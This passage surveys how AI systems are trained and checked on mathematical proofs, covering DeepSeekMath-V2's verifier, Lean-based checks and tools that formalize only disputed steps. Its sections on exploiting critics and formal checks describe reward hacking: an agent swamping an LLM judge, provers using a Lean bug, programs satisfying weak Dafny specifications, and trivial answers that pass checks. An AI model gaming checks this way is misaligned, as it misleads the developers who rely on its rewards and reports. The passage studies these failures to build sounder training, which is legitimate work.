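At the 2024 IMO, experts wrote the formal statements by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, each after two to three days of computing. A second DeepMind system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

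### Training on a critic's verdicts

The Chinese company DeepSeek used a language model as the check instead. According to *DeepSeekMath-V2*, the company's researchers collected 17,503 olympiad-style problems, had a model write proofs, and had experts grade a sample of the proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained a critic, which they call a verifier, to predict the grades. The verifier's reward is $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s$ is the expert's grade and $s'$ is the verifier's.

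To discourage invented errors, they added a meta-verifier, a second model trained to predict experts' ratings on a sample of the verifier's reports. The verifier's reward became its original score multiplied by the meta-verifier's score, so a report full of invented errors earned little. The average quality score of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the grades. The meta-verifier assigned these quality scores, so some of the increase may reflect reports that fit its scoring more closely without being better.

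The next step was to train a model to write a proof and then grade it. The verifier's grade for the proof makes up 76% of the reward. The other 24% depends on how closely the model's own grade matches the verifier's and on the quality of its self-evaluation. The table shows the reward when the format is correct and the self-evaluation gets full marks for quality.

| Verifier's grade | Model's own grade | Reward |
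|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows reward a model for admitting an error that the verifier detects. But the reward depends on the verifier's grade, not on whether the proof is correct, so if the verifier accepts a flawed proof, the model earns more by calling it correct than by admitting the flaw.

As the proofs improved, the verifier needed harder examples, and experts took longer to grade them. In the last two rounds, DeepSeek replaced the experts with an automatic procedure. The verifier examined each proof many times, and meta-verification checked the errors it reported. A proof with enough confirmed errors got the lowest grade the verifier had given it, and a proof with no confirmed errors got a 1. DeepSeek sent unclear cases to experts or removed them from the dataset.

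Spot checks showed good agreement with experts, but if every run misses a flaw, the proof enters the training data labeled correct, and the next verifier learns to accept similar proofs. Kong and colleagues avoid this by rewarding their critic for matching errors that experts have marked.

For the hardest problems, DeepSeek's system wrote 64 proofs, examined each one 64 times and revised the best. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 examinations, for up to 16 rounds. Any flaws left in a proof that passes are mostly ones the system nearly always misses.

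Human experts graded the final proofs. The system solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the top human score was 90. These grades show that training against a critic can produce correct proofs. The paper's results on repeated revision are weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's own verifier graded them and may have given proofs higher scores for being more persuasive as well as for being better.

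### Successors in 2026

Other developers have built on this work. *QED-Nano* (2026) trains a small model with rewards from a grader that follows a rubric, and one version starts from a model already trained on DeepSeek's proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses most of DeepSeek's reward design for a much larger NVIDIA system but leaves out the reward for self-evaluation.

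At the 2026 IMO, the NVIDIA system wrote 384 attempts at each problem in the first round and accepted a proof only if it gave the proof full marks in all 16 of its judgments. Official graders awarded the system 30 out of 42, one point above the gold threshold. Its own verifier had estimated about 32. A separate jury of models that Moshkov and colleagues ran afterwards also estimated about 32. Both overrated the proofs for Problems 3 and 6, which the official graders gave one point each.

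An error of two points is small after so many attempts, which suggests that strict, repeated criticism works well on competition problems. But the second jury made the same mistake, although it had taken no part in the search. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that the models share a blind spot, in which case a fresh model would be a poor substitute for a human grader.

The search also continued after the deadline and found a new proof for Problem 6. The verifier scored it higher than the submitted proof but didn't accept it, and independent mathematicians unofficially gave it 4 out of 7. In this case, at least, the proof with the higher verifier score was also the better one.

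### Exploiting a critic

A critic's average error rate is a poor guide to its value in training. Suppose a critic accepts 90% of correct proofs and 2% of wrong ones, but 95% of one rare kind that makes up 1% of wrong proofs. Hardly anyone will notice that kind in a test. A system trained against this critic is rewarded more often for the rare kind than for correct proofs, and the rare kind may be easier to write. If the system learns to write nothing else, the false acceptance rate rises from 2% to 95%.

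*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports a similar problem from training an agent against a language-model judge. The agent learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complicated material, which overwhelmed the judge and made it accept failures. Adding a check on style stopped this. Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking, meaning that a system earns its reward without doing the intended task. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict which of a judge's flaws a model will exploit, so that developers can screen judges before training.

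These examples don't show how often mathematical critics fail in the same way. *DeepSeekMath-V2* doesn't report its verifier's false acceptance rate before and after the proof-writing model trained against it, a comparison that would reveal the problem. The experts' contest grades rule out a complete collapse, but they cover only a few dozen problems.

### Exploiting a formal check

Systems have exploited formal checks too, usually without deceiving the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in Lean, since fixed, that let a tactic report success even though the kernel had never checked the theorem. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. The model's developers had reported the exploit themselves, according to *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026). *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends that training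 rewards use the strictest available checks, including the list of axioms each proof depends on.

A loose formal statement is harder to fix because the software is working correctly. Tan trained models to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The share of the reward they earned rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of this gain came from exploiting weak specifications. For example, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in order. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks, a new round of training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. The tasks and the training method both changed, so these figures don't show how much of the first gain came from exploits.

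Problems that ask for an answer create another loophole. A prover asked how many primes there are below 100 could enter "the number of primes below 100" as its answer and prove it correct in one line. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) points out that Lean checks the proof but not whether the prover worked out the answer, and reports that this leads to reward hacking.

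*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) finds the same pattern in logic tasks. The model has to find a general rule that covers every positive example and no negative one. A plain list of the positive examples passes the check without containing a rule. Models trained on these tasks learned to pass the check without doing the reasoning the designers intended.

### Is formal checking the safer training signal?

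The argument for Lean is that if the statement is fixed and the kernel is sound, only valid proofs earn a reward, so more training can't teach a system to prove false statements. Software bugs are exceptions, but they have definite fixes, and developers can recheck old proofs after each fix. A critic's blind spots are harder to eliminate because someone has to notice each one, and training may then uncover another.

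One reply is that the weak point moves to the statement. AlphaProof could tolerate mistranslations because the prover didn't write the statements it had to prove. If developers instead rewarded a translator whenever the prover succeeded, the translator would get the most reward by writing easy statements, and those with contradictory hypotheses are among the easiest to prove. Hubert and colleagues avoided this incentive by training their translator on translations that AlphaProof could prove equivalent to an expert's. Lean is therefore the safer signal only for a prover that doesn't write its own statements.

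Some mistranslations are detectable. For example, if a problem has only one answer but Lean accepts proofs of two different values, the Lean statement is faulty. *Magenta* (2026) adds a language-model judge after the Lean check. The judge compares the written problem and solution with the Lean statement and proof, and reports any part of the argument that the Lean proof leaves out. The judge is useful at the end of a run, but if developers made its verdict part of the training reward, the system could learn to fool it.

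Another reply is that Lean gives no signal where formalization fails. Because of Mathlib's limitations in olympiad geometry, Hubert and colleagues left geometry out of their benchmark of past IMO problems and gave the 2024 geometry problem to the second system. In combinatorics, their translator correctly translated only 33% of the IMO problems, and AlphaProof solved 20% of past IMO problems, compared with more than 70% in algebra and number theory. AlphaProof also learned nothing from attempts that ended without a proof. A critic can examine any written proof and give partial credit to a nearly correct one, which makes it easier for a system to improve on problems it can't yet solve.

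In competition mathematics, this advantage had become small by 2025, when the Lean-based Seed-Prover solved as many of that year's IMO problems as DeepSeek's critic-trained model. It is larger in fields whose definitions nobody has put into Lean.

Developers who have to train against a critic can keep another grader out of the process. In *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), a model other than the one that wrote the proofs audited each solution to the 2026 IMO problems, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Both steps came after the runs had ended, so the system couldn't adjust its proofs to the grades. If someone uses those grades to choose or train the next version, the grading is no longer separate from the process.

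## Formalizing only the disputed steps

Translating a whole proof into Lean takes a lot of work, but a critic's objection usually concerns a single step, which is much easier to translate. This suggests using critics to look for doubtful steps and Lean to settle disputes about them.

### The procedure

1. A language model splits the argument into claims. For each one, it records the assumptions in force and the earlier claims it relies on.
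2. One or more critics read the argument and mark the claims they doubt, with a reason.
3. A translator writes each doubtful claim in Lean, together with its hypotheses. Another model compares the Lean statement with the original, and the translator tries again if they differ.
4. A prover searches for a Lean proof of the claim and for a Lean proof of its negation.
5. The system sends the result to the critic or to a person, who decides what it means for the argument.

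The negation has to apply to the quantifiers too. For example, "every number with property H has property C" becomes "some number has H but not C", so a single counterexample refutes the claim.

| Result | What Lean accepted | What it means if the translation is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | A proof of the claim | The claim follows from its hypotheses, though the author's reason for it may still be bad |
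| Refuted | A proof of the negation | The step is wrong |
| Neither | Nothing | The dispute is still open |

If the Lean translation leaves out a hypothesis, the formal claim is stronger than the original, so a proof is still reliable but a refutation may not show that the original step is wrong. Adding a hypothesis makes the claim weaker, so a refutation is still reliable but a proof may not establish the original step.

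### A disputed step about primes

Take the theorem that 24 divides $p^2 - 1$ for every prime $p$ greater than 3.

1. $p^2 - 1 = (p-1)(p+1)$.
2. Since $p$ is odd, $p-1$ and $p+1$ are consecutive even numbers. One of them is a multiple of 4, so 8 divides their product.
3. One of the numbers $p-1$, $p$ and $p+1$ is a multiple of 3, and it isn't $p$. So 3 divides $(p-1)(p+1)$.
4. Since 8 and 3 have no common factor, 24 divides the product.

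Suppose a critic objects that step 3 gives no reason why 3 can't divide $p$. The translator takes step 3 out of the proof and writes this:

```
theorem step3 (p : ℕ) (hp : Nat.Prime p) :
    3 ∣ (p - 1) * (p + 1)
```

The prover can't prove this, but it can prove the negation:

```
theorem step3_fails :
    ∃ p : ℕ, Nat.Prime p ∧ ¬ 3 ∣ (p - 1) * (p + 1) :=
  ⟨3, by norm_num⟩
```

For $p = 3$ the product is $2 \cdot 4 = 8$, which isn't a multiple of 3. The critic receives the result "refuted, with $p = 3$" and compares it with the theorem, which covers only primes greater than 3. The translator had left out that condition because it appears in the theorem but not in step 3.

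The translator adds the hypothesis `(h3 : 3 < p)`. The prover now succeeds because the only prime divisible by 3 is 3 itself, so the critic can withdraw the objection.

If the prover had only tried to prove the first version, it would have failed, and a user might have blamed the author. The counterexample made the translator's mistake easy to see. If the author's theorem had been about all primes greater than 2, $p = 3$ would have shown that it was false.

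### Systems that check every step

Researchers were combining written and formal proofs before critics could reliably pick out bad steps. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022) turns a written proof into a formal outline with gaps, which an automatic prover then fills. Its purpose is to find a formal proof, not to judge the written one. *Don't Trust: Verify* (2024) uses Isabelle to check a language model's solutions to quantitative problems. In *StepProof* (2025), Hu, Grechuk and colleagues formalized proofs one sentence at a time instead of all at once, and found that small manual edits to the written proof made the translation more successful.

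Safe, the 2025 system that turns the steps of a solution into small Lean theorems, skips only steps that need no check and those it can't translate. Liu and colleagues used it to choose one of five solutions to each problem. When Llama 3.1 wrote the solutions, a single attempt gave the right answer to 49.1% of the problems in MATH-500. Choosing by the Lean results alone raised this to 55.1%. A critic that scores each step reached 58.1%, and the two together reached 60.0%. The most any method of choosing could have reached was 70.8%, the share of problems for which at least one of the five answers was right.

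Checking every step took a lot of computation. Safe made about seven proof attempts per step on average, and Liu and colleagues estimate that Safe needs 4 to 8 times as many model calls per step as the critic.

*LeanTutor* (Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version of the Berkeley tutoring system. The system translates a student's proof into Lean one step at a time, adding each step to the code so far. If Lean reports only that the proof is unfinished, the system counts the step as correct and continues. After any other error, it marks the step as wrong and stops.

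This rule can mistake a translation error for an error in the proof. LeanTutor used a small model, GPT-4o mini, to translate elementary proofs about the natural numbers. Even with a reference solution, the model correctly translated only 57% of single steps and only 18% of correct proofs from beginning to end. Whenever a bad translation failed to compile, LeanTutor attributed the error to the student.

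The same group's newer system, *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026), works much better. The group tested it with 23 students on a linear algebra course. LeanSide separates assertions, such as "$M$ is at most $S$", from declarations, such as "let $M$ be the largest entry". It turns each assertion into a Lean lemma, tries to prove it, and then tries to combine the lemmas into a proof of the theorem.

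The students submitted 137 proofs. Experts judged 56 of them fully correct, and LeanSide wrongly reported an error in 11 of these and called another 4 incomplete. It rarely passed a proof that was wrong or incomplete. At the level of single steps, the results were:

| | Correct steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,038 | 117 |
| Translated unfaithfully | 18 (2%) | 22 (19%) |
| Translated faithfully but misjudged | 40 | 1 |

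The translator was far more likely to alter a wrong step than a correct one. Often a student had made a small slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, so the matrices in a product had incompatible sizes. Lean can't state such a claim, so the translator kept editing the code until it compiled, which corrected the slip. The one wrong step that was misjudged was accepted because LeanSide classified it as a repetition of a known fact and never checked it.

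LeanSide also translates each Lean statement back into ordinary language for the student. None of the students knew enough Lean to write a proof, but they spotted 83% of the unfaithful translations. That is encouraging for the last step of the procedure, where a person has to interpret the result. Lean's error messages were less helpful, since only 61 of the 97 messages about single steps described the actual mistake, even after translation into ordinary language.

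### Systems that select steps

*HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2025) checks steps while a model is still writing its solution. The model decides which steps are critical and pauses to have them checked. A prover then tries to prove the claim and its negation in parallel. The model can continue if the claim is proved, or revise the step if the negation is proved. If the prover proves neither, the model can try another approach or continue cautiously.

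The closest thing to a direct comparison between checking selected steps and checking all of them is a test of HERMES, which checks selected steps, against an updated version of Safe, which checks all of them, using the same translator and prover. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the writer, HERMES raised the share of correct answers from 50% to 70% on the 2025 AIME, an American competition, and from 25.6% to 33.6% on a harder set called HARDMath2. Safe reached 60% and 30.3% by choosing among five solutions. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the two methods differed by three problems there. HERMES may have scored higher because it can change a solution before it is finished, which Safe can't do.

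DeepSeek invoked a check about 10 times per AIME problem. The prover proved 76% of the translated steps, and human reviewers considered 80% of the translations faithful. Of 100 steps from the AIME and an easier problem set that the prover could neither prove nor refute, 30 were about geometry.

Translation limited HERMES's accuracy more than proof search did. In a test on HARDMath2 with an older DeepSeek model and one translation attempt per step, raising proof attempts from 1 to 16 increased accuracy only from 15.6% to 16.6%. Using four translation attempts and four proof attempts raised it to 30.3%.

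The system closest to the procedure above is FaithSieve. Its task, as Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, define it, is to find the first wrong step in a proof or to report that there is none. It works like this:

1. A model splits the proof into small transitions and records the assumptions and the current goal before and after each one.
2. The model gives each transition a suspicion score from 0 to 1. FaithSieve selects the earliest transition that scores above 0.6, along with a few of those before it.
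3. For each selected transition, the model writes down what has to be true. If the proof splits into cases, for example, the cases must cover every possibility.
4. SymPy, a computer algebra program, checks pure arithmetic. Lean checks the rest, and the prover tries to prove claims that look right and refute those that look wrong.
5. FaithSieve ignores a Lean result if the translation isn't faithful enough. It then names the earliest step with reliable evidence against it. If there is none, a model weighs everything and decides.

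Wang and colleagues tested FaithSieve on 350 expert-labelled proofs in algebra and number theory. They also tested versions with parts of the system removed to see what each part contributed. The table shows how often each version correctly identified the faulty step or correctly reported that there was no error.

| Version | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 81.4% | 74.0% |
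| Small transitions, without formal checks | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| Looser standard for translations | 70.9% | 70.9% |
| Original steps, not split into transitions | 60.9% | 62.3% |
| A critic reading the proof directly | 72.3% | 53.7% |

The formal checks helped GPT-5.4 get 28 more proofs right. For the much smaller Qwen model, most of the improvement came from splitting the proof, and the formal checks added only three points. With a looser standard for translations, both models did slightly worse than with no formal checks. A Lean result about the wrong claim can apparently lead a system to drop a good objection or accept a bad one.

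On 200 university-level proofs, GPT-5.4's score rose from 75% with direct reading to 84.5% with the complete system, though its score on convex optimization proofs didn't change. GPT-4o, an old model by 2026 standards, wrote all of these proofs, and errors by newer models may be harder to find.

Splitting the proof well also matters for systems that formalize the whole proof. In *Efficient Test-Time Optimization for Multi-Agent Proof Autoformalization*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a pipeline translate 184 proofs into Lean, then let it revise one stage of its work in response to Lean's errors. After five rounds, Lean accepted 51% of the proofs when the pipeline revised how it had split them, 45% when it revised the Lean statements, and 34% when it revised the Lean proofs.

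| System | Which steps it formalizes | Does it try to refute a step? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | All that need a check | No |
| LeanTutor | All, up to the first error | No |
| LeanSide | All assertions | No |
| HERMES | Those the writing model considers critical | Yes, every time |
| FaithSieve | The earliest suspicious one and a few before it | Yes, if the step looks wrong |

### Errors that nobody disputes

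If Lean checks only the disputed steps, it can confirm or overturn objections but can't find an error that every critic missed. The main benefit is therefore fewer false rejections, which makes it practical to use a critic that objects much more readily.

Suppose a critic disputes 10% of correct steps, each independently of the others. It then has an 88% chance of wrongly disputing at least one step in a correct 20-step proof, so rejecting every proof it disputes would reject most correct ones. If Lean proves 80% of the wrongly disputed steps, only 2% of correct steps stay in doubt, and the chance that a correct proof has an unresolved objection falls to 33%. The critic's threshold for objecting can therefore stay low enough to catch most real errors.

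As a precaution, FaithSieve checks a few transitions before the first suspicious one. Wang and colleagues report that more than 80% of its suspicion scores are below 0.2 or above 0.8. Since few scores fall in between, an error the model misses probably has a score far below the threshold, so lowering the threshold a little wouldn't help much.

The problem may be worse in HERMES, because the model that writes a step also determines whether it is checked. Errors made with high confidence may therefore go unchecked.

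Formalizing a random sample of the undisputed steps would at least show how common missed errors are. If all 100 steps in a sample turn out to be right, the share of undisputed steps that are wrong is probably below 3%.

### Missing context

Taking a step out of its proof often drops a condition the step needs, such as $p > 3$ in the example. LeanSide had the same problem when students wrote $P = U\Sigma V$ without stating that the variables were matrices. The translator could translate them as real numbers, and a correct step would then fail.

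FaithSieve measures how much context a translation keeps. It scores the premises, the conclusion and the overall meaning from 0 to 1 and combines the scores like this:

$$S = \sqrt{S_{\text{premises}} \cdot S_{\text{conclusion}}} \cdot S_{\text{overall}}.$$

The first translation of step 3 kept the premise that $p$ is prime but lost the other, that $p > 3$, which turned a true claim into a false one. With a premise score of 0.5 and full marks otherwise, it would still get a fairly high total of $S \approx 0.71$. FaithSieve therefore also sends a translation back if any critical part has a low score, whatever the total. A language model assigns all of these scores, so the method has the weaknesses of any critic that judges whether a formal statement is faithful.

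HERMES stores every claim that Lean has proved and adds the three most relevant ones to each new translation as hypotheses. Without this memory, accuracy on the AIME fell from 66.7% (20 problems) to 60% (18 problems), which is only weak evidence that the memory helps.

Adding earlier claims as context is risky because a false claim can make a later step provable for the wrong reason. HERMES avoids this by using only claims that already have Lean proofs. A system that checks only a few selected steps usually has to assume some unproved earlier claims, so its results are reliable only if those claims are true.

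### Steps that don't fit together

A proof can fail even if each of its steps is valid on its own. Suppose step 2 of the example showed only that 4 divides the product, but step 4 still relied on 8 dividing it. A translator who formalizes each step separately might write step 4 as "if 8 and 3 divide a number, then 24 divides it". Lean would accept both steps, but the proof would never have shown that 8 divides the product.

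Lean can check how the steps fit together even if most of them have no formal proof:

```
theorem main (p : ℕ) (hp : Nat.Prime p) (h3 : 3 < p) :
    24 ∣ p ^ 2 - 1 := by
  have s1 : p ^ 2 - 1 = (p - 1) * (p + 1) := sorry
  have s2 : 8 ∣ (p - 1) * (p + 1) := sorry
  have s3 : 3 ∣ (p - 1) * (p + 1) := step3 p hp h3
  rw [s1]
  omega
```

Steps 1 and 2 are undisputed, so `sorry` stands in for their proofs. Step 3 uses the lemma the prover already proved. The tactic `omega`, which handles simple whole-number arithmetic, then derives the conclusion. If `s2` had 4 in place of 8, `omega` would fail. Someone still has to translate every claim, but the prover only has to prove the disputed step and show that the conclusion follows from the steps.

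LeanSide does something similar after it has proved all the lemmas. This is how it detects proofs whose steps are all correct but don't reach the conclusion, as in 24 of the 137 student proofs.

### Gaps that the prover fills

A strong prover creates the opposite problem. Suppose a student's whole proof is "$p$ is a prime greater than 3, so 24 divides $p^2 - 1$." This step is the theorem itself, which a strong prover can prove. Lean's acceptance shows that the claim is true, but the student hasn't given an argument for it.

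Splitting the proof into small transitions, as FaithSieve does, keeps the prover from bypassing a step the author wrote down, but it doesn't help when the author left the step out.

Mehta and colleagues added a detector for such jumps to the tutoring system, which compares the Lean proof with a grading rubric. In LeanSide, the prover draws on a library of lemmas, some of which correspond to rubric items. For the theorem about primes, these rubric lemmas might state that 8 divides the product and that 3 divides it. If the proof of a single step uses more than one rubric lemma, LeanSide warns the student about a large jump. If combining the steps takes more than two rubric lemmas, it treats the whole proof as incomplete.

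This is a sensible way to measure a gap, though it improved agreement with human graders only slightly in Mehta and colleagues' test. It also needs a rubric, and therefore a known solution, which a new research proof doesn't have.

One alternative is to limit the prover. If a weak prover can prove a step in a few seconds, an expert reader would probably accept it without further explanation, while a step that takes a long search may need more justification from the author. A weak prover also fails on more of the valid steps, so users should treat its failures as requests for detail, not evidence of an error.

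*LeanPRM* (2026) deals with jumps earlier, when it builds training data for critics. It generates Lean proofs in small steps, each with a matching explanation in ordinary language, and doesn't allow one automated call to skip several written claims. Critics therefore train on examples in which the explanation and the Lean proof follow the same argument.

### When selective checking pays

A simple model shows when formalizing only the disputed steps makes sense. Let $r$ be the cost for critics to read one step, $c$ the cost of a formal check, and $h$ the cost for a person to settle a step that is still in doubt. Critics dispute a share $d$ of all steps, and a share $u$ of the steps checked in Lean remain undecided.

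To estimate errors, suppose critics dispute a share $s$ of the flawed steps, a formal check wrongly clears a share $m$ of the flawed steps it is given, and the person is always right. The example uses $r = 1$, $c = 6$, $h = 100$, $d = 10\%$, $u = 20\%$, $s = 80\%$ and $m = 5\%$. The values of $c$ and $u$ roughly match Safe's results, and the others are illustrative.

| What to formalize | Cost per step | Example | Share of flaws missed | Example |
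|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $r + dh$ | 11 | $1-s$ | 20% |
| Disputed steps | $r + d(c + uh)$ | 3.6 | $1-s+sm$ | 24% |
| Everything | $c + uh$ | 26 | $m$ | 5% |

Formalizing the disputed steps is cheaper than formalizing nothing if $c < (1-u)h$, meaning that a formal check costs less than the human work it saves. In the example, this is true unless Lean leaves more than 94% of the disputed steps undecided. That could happen in a field whose basic definitions aren't in Mathlib, where it is better to send disputes straight to a person. Disputed steps are probably harder to prove than average, so 20% may be too low for $u$. At 50%, selective checking would cost 6.6 per step, still less than 11.

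This saving comes with a slightly higher risk of missing a flaw, because Lean occasionally accepts a flawed step that a person would have caught. The comparison with formalizing everything is more important. If 1% of 10,000 steps are flawed, formalizing everything would catch 19 more of the 100 flaws than selective checking, at an extra cost of 224,000, or about 11,800 per additional flaw caught. That would pay a person to settle 118 disputes. Spending that much would be a waste for homework but could be worth it for a theorem that hundreds of other papers will use.

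A stricter critic is often a better choice. If it disputes 30% of all steps and catches 95% of the flawed ones, selective checking takes 8.8 units per step, a third of what formalizing everything would take, and misses only about 10% of the flaws.

The advantage of selective checking shrinks as formal checking gets cheaper and leaves fewer steps undecided. With $c = 1$ and $u = 2\%$, formalizing everything costs 3 per step and selective checking costs 1.3, so each extra flaw caught by formalizing everything costs about 900, down from 11,800.

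Formalizing a whole proof is already cheap. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works alongside Anthropic's Claude Code to formalize complete theorems and proofs from research-level sources. An attempt costs $1.55, and for 79.8% of the theorems at least one of four attempts produced a complete Lean proof of the right statement. At that price, anyone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true might as well try to formalize all of it. But Jana and colleagues found no reliable way to check whether a Lean proof follows the written one, so someone who needs to know whether the written proof is correct still has to check its steps.
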